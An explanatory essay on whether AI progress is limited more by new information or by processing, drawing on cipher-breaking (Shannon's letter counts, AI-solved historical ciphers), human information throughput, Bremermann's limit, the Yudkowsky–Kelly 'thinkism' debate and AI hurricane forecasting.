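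Epoch AI, a research group, got less impressive results when it tried models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models scored 65 per cent on average. The following month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

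To improve itself, a machine also has to be able to tell which of two designs is better. Otherwise it may throw the better one away. TasteVal's models could avoid this problem because a program scored every attempt. Without a score, even experienced people often disagree. Anthropic built a test in which researchers judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research without running them, and estimates that other researchers would agree with the test's answers 77 per cent of the time.

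Experiments in AI research are often closer to calculation than to gathering new information. In TasteVal, the model could read the training data and the data used for its practice scores from the beginning. Apart from chance effects in the hardware and the code, those scores followed from data and programs that already existed. An observer with unlimited computing power would have learned almost nothing from the experiments, but the model learned a lot because it could not have worked out the results without the chip. An AI that improves AI may therefore be able to make a lot of progress as AlphaGo Zero did, by doing a great deal of computation with very little new information from outside.

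Other questions, such as whether a drug works or whether people find a chatbot's advice useful, depend on facts that may not be in any data the machine has. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a doctor still has to wait for the patients in a trial to recover, though it may need fewer patients if it designs the trial well.

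## How close do real minds and machines come to the information limit?

A doctor running a drug trial has to wait for information, whereas a codebreaker with a long coded letter may already have all the information needed to read it and lack only the means to process it. For most problems, nobody can say how much could be worked out from the available information, but Shannon found a way to calculate this for some ciphers.

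### How much text does a codebreaker need?

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for one other letter throughout the message. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information (log₂ 26!).

The codebreaker gets these bits from the predictability of English. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. In ordinary English each letter carries only about 1.5 bits on average, and the remaining 3.2 bits are redundancy. Redundancy gives the key away because a wrong key will usually turn the message into something that isn't English. The number of letters needed is therefore about

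88 / 3.2 ≈ 28.

A three-letter cryptogram such as XQZ could mean "the", "dog" or "why", and no amount of intelligence will show which. Shannon reported in 1949 that a 30-letter cryptogram nearly always has only one solution, but that it is usually easy to find several for a 20-letter one. The boundary is approximate because estimates of the redundancy of English differ. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts English at about 1 bit per letter, which would lower the length needed for a single solution to about 24 letters.

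Above the boundary, the solver lacks only processing. A machine trying a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years to try every key. Yet people solve these puzzles over breakfast, because a partly correct key produces partly readable words, much as each wheel of Ashby's bicycle lock clicks when it reaches the right digit.

### Old messages, new readers

In 1809 someone on Napoleon's side sent one of his generals a letter in cipher, two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters that gave the positions of French and allied troops. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an engineer named Carter Church solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (The News International, 2026) adds that the model worked from a blurry scan of a 1969 French Army journal. So for 57 years,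 anyone with the journal who knew French and the period had everything needed to solve it.

That is less impressive than it sounds, since a person might have done the job in only a few weeks. The letter had gone unread because nobody had spent those weeks on it, and Church's explanation is that historians have more important problems to solve.

In October Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP (in a report carried by The Straits Times) that people using AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. He expects some of the rest to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data. An earlier case may illustrate what he means. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) describes a coded paragraph that a French ambassador wrote in 1574, which may have been too short to solve by any amount of analysis. Sergey Ryabov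 solved it by finding a letter from 1578 with the decipherment written in the margin.

One of the new solutions is to a cipher in a 1653 book by the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that the model deciphered the two lines of 32 numbers in 44 minutes. The cipher comes straight after 32 petitions. The first number in each line picks out a word in the first petition, the second number a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of these words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II.

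Nobody could have read this 64-letter text from the numbers alone. A 5 can mean one letter in one place and a different letter in the next, so almost any 64 letters of English would fit. The key was on the preceding pages, but people had looked for it outside the book.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, took this as further evidence that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing. Some of Schneier's readers were less convinced. One linked to an attempted refutation, and another asked whether the cipher appears in the original edition at all, since Jaff used a reprint from 1834. If Jaff's word counts are right, the cipher's absence from the original would cast doubt on who wrote it, but not on the decoded message. By the same measure of redundancy, a wrong rule would turn 64 numbers into readable English about once in 2²⁰⁵ attempts, so the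 model could have tried billions of rules without finding a false solution.

The model also deciphered a longer, 285-number cipher by Urquhart, except for nine letters that come out as nonsense. Perhaps Urquhart made a mistake, or the printer got some numbers wrong. If so, the correct numbers may be lost, and even a cleverer model could only guess.

### Ten bits a second

Most human activity has to keep up with events, though a codebreaker can take years over a message. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated how fast people turn information into action. They counted the different things a person could have done in a given time and took the logarithm of that number. They ignored differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

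| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled deck | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

The memory and cube figures come from record holders. Zheng and Meister conclude that people have an information throughput of about 10 bits per second. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister describe the ratio of sensory intake to behaviour, about 100 million to one, as perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

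The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Its source also reports rates of 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 39 for speech, but only 13 for listening to English, probably because the underlying studies allow for redundancy in different ways. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, puts the bottleneck at less than 50 bits per second. Angle's company makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but even this higher figure hardly reduces the gap.

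Many people object that they see a whole scene in rich detail at a glance. Zheng and Meister reply that this is an illusion, because we see sharply only near the centre of our gaze and can look anywhere else as soon as we want to. To test this, they suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the room.

Another objection is that the brain may absorb a great deal unconsciously. Zheng and Meister answer with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to a world in which lines lay within a 40-degree range instead of 180, which is a change of log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This answer works for stripes, but they are only one example, and the voices and faces that people learn without trying are much less uniform. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could in principle be faster, though they know of no convincing account of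 how.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube has to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct the movement by touch, yet the method counts only the choice of turn. So the estimate measures how fast people make choices that affect the task. Whether people form plans faster than that in their heads is still an open question.

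The information limit concerns only information about the thing to be chosen, and most of what reaches a typist's eyes has nothing to do with what to type. The ratio of 100 million therefore doesn't measure how far people are from the limit. A typist who copies a page without errors has used all the relevant information on it, and could not choose the keys any better with sharper eyesight.

### A child and a language model

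Learning a language from examples allows a fairer comparison, because people and machines both do it. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, takes 100 million words as roughly the most a child hears by age thirteen. Leading companies seldom publish how much text they train their models on, but the published figure for Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, is about 36 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is perhaps 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many as the child hears.

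The comparison is unfair in both directions. The model is trained on text in more than a hundred languages and learns law and chemistry as well as grammar. The child can see what people are talking about and ask questions. Evolution has also prepared the child's brain for the task, a point Ashby made when people compared brains with computers.

Kimura roughly estimated that natural selection had accumulated 100 million bits of genetic information since the Cambrian period, for the whole body. By comparison, the words a child hears carry about 500 million bits, at 1 bit per letter and five letters per word. English vocabulary is far too recent to be in the genome, but the genome could contain a very efficient way of learning a vocabulary.

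The best BabyLM entries do well on grammar tests after reading no more words than a child hears. So large models probably read far more than they need to learn grammar, though not necessarily more than they need for everything else they learn. Children at least show that a learner can become fluent with far fewer words, and to that extent today's models are far from the limit.

### Bremermann's limit

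Processing has a physical limit too. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that no system, living or artificial, can process more than about 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. His argument combines two pieces of physics. Mass m is equivalent to an energy mc², and quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given energy can pass from one distinguishable state to another. Dividing the energy by Planck's constant h gives

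mc²/h ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ per second for one gram.

Real machines operate far below this limit. The H100, the chip used in the TasteVal experiments, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, more than thirty powers of ten below the limit for a single gram.

The limit still matters, as Ashby showed in "Some Consequences of Bremermann's Limit for Information Processing Systems" (reprinted by Conant), because exhaustive search fails even for problems that look modest. An 18 by 18 square of lamps, each either on or off, has 2³²⁴, or about 3 × 10⁹⁷, possible patterns. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for as long as the Earth has existed, would have processed about 10⁹² bits. If only one pattern were right and testing each took only one bit, the computer would have tested fewer than one pattern in 100,000.

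A quantum computer could search N possibilities in about √N steps, but this would only double the number of lamps it could manage. Anyone who solves a problem of this size must therefore avoid testing most of the possibilities, for example by settling the lamps one at a time.

### "That Alien Message" and "thinkism"

People are far from the physical limit on processing, and language models are probably far from the limit on learning from data. Would a reasoner much better than either need much new data?

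Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 story, "That Alien Message", that a superintelligence would need very little information. In the story, a world of exceptionally clever people receives a message in the stars, with long intervals in which to study each part. The parts are pictures from another universe, and the people infer a great deal about its physics from only a few of them. Yudkowsky then asks the reader to imagine a superintelligence in the same position, watching us through a webcam. He thought that by the third frame of a falling apple it would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not as its favourite.

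Counting bits does not rule out Yudkowsky's claim that a reasoner would think of general relativity after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple. The frames contain millions of bits, and the basic laws of gravity are short enough to fit on a T-shirt. The third frame is also the first that can show acceleration, since two frames show only how far the apple has moved. But most of the bits describe the apple and the background. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes the apple's fall by roughly one part in a billion, which a picture a thousand pixels high cannot show. The frames therefore carry practically no information that favours Einstein's theory over Newton's. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim because thinking of a theory requires processing rather than evidence, though the reasoner would need better measurements to know that the theory is true.

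Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, took the opposite side the same year in his essay "Thinkism", his word for the belief that progress is slow mainly because we lack intelligence. Kelly argued that no mind, however powerful, could work out how the human body functions by reading the existing scientific literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to do experiments, and thinking cannot speed up many of them, because cells divide and bodies age at their own pace. A simulation can run faster than a body, but researchers must check it against real bodies before trusting it.

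This is the worry that experiments slow down self-improving machines, applied to knowledge in general. It is convincing about ageing but less so about all of science, because scientists do not always extract everything from the data they have. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Astronomers had this clue for 56 years before Einstein explained it. But they had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to test his theory's new prediction of how much the sun bends starlight.

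So both can be right about different questions, and the answer in a given field depends on how much information its existing records hold that has not yet been extracted. That is hard to know in advance, but if a new method does much better than an old one with the same data, it shows that the old method missed useful information.

### What the hurricane forecasts had missed

Hurricane forecasting comes close to such an experiment. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), three-day forecasts from a Google DeepMind AI model are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* quotes the abstract of the August 2026 *Nature* paper, which reports an average advantage of a day or more over leading operational models for storms from 2023 to 2025.

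The model has also done well since then. In early October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that by September the model's track forecasts for the year had been more accurate than even the official ones.

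Did it simply have better data? Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, list what it learned from:

- an archive of the world's weather, from 1979 to January 2018, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts made by combining past observations with its own physics model;
- the starting points of the European centre's own later forecasts;
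- records of the position, strength and size of past tropical storms.

DeepMind's model forecasts from the two most recent states of the atmosphere, in much the same form as the state from which the European physics model starts. It therefore has little or no information about a storm now at sea that the physics model lacks. A physics model calculates what the air will do from equations, and past storms affect it only when people use them to improve those equations. DeepMind's model has an advantage because it learns directly from decades of weather records. Forecasters had those records too, and their statistical models had used some of them, but in a much simpler way.

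A comparison between two of DeepMind's models is cleaner, because they learned from largely the same archive. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that FGN, the design behind the hurricane model, predicted storm tracks three days ahead about as accurately as its predecessor, GenCast, predicted them two days ahead. Part of the gain may come from FGN's shorter time steps, which make a storm easier to follow, but most of it remained when the researchers gave FGN the longer steps. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found a smaller difference between the two models for storms in 2025. FGN gave better track probabilities than GenCast for only 61 per cent of 41 storms, whereas it beat the European centre's physics-based forecasts for about 90 per cent.

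By the data-processing inequality, any extra accuracy from the same data must come from information that was already in the data. The older forecasts therefore fell well short of the limit, which supports Yudkowsky's argument. However, the model had far more data than Yudkowsky's reasoner, which had only three frames. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources WeatherNext AI Cyclone Forecasting Model* (2026) puts the model's training data at 20 terabytes, in addition to the storm records.

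Kelly could add that those terabytes exist only because people spent decades launching satellites and flying aircraft into storms. Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center told AFP (in a report republished by eNCA) that physics-based models had built the baseline from which the AI models learned. New measurements still help. *WeatherNext 3*, DeepMind's description of a newer model, reports that adding satellite data and weather-station readings clearly improved forecasts of rain and local temperature.

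However, the researchers did not have to wait years to find out whether the hurricane model worked, because they could test it on past storms that were not in its training data. Such tests require good records, and no comparable records exist for a drug that nobody has taken yet.

Nobody knows how much more accurate weather forecasts could become with existing observations. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until a forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Beyond that point, a better model can't help, and forecasters would need more precise measurements of today's weather.
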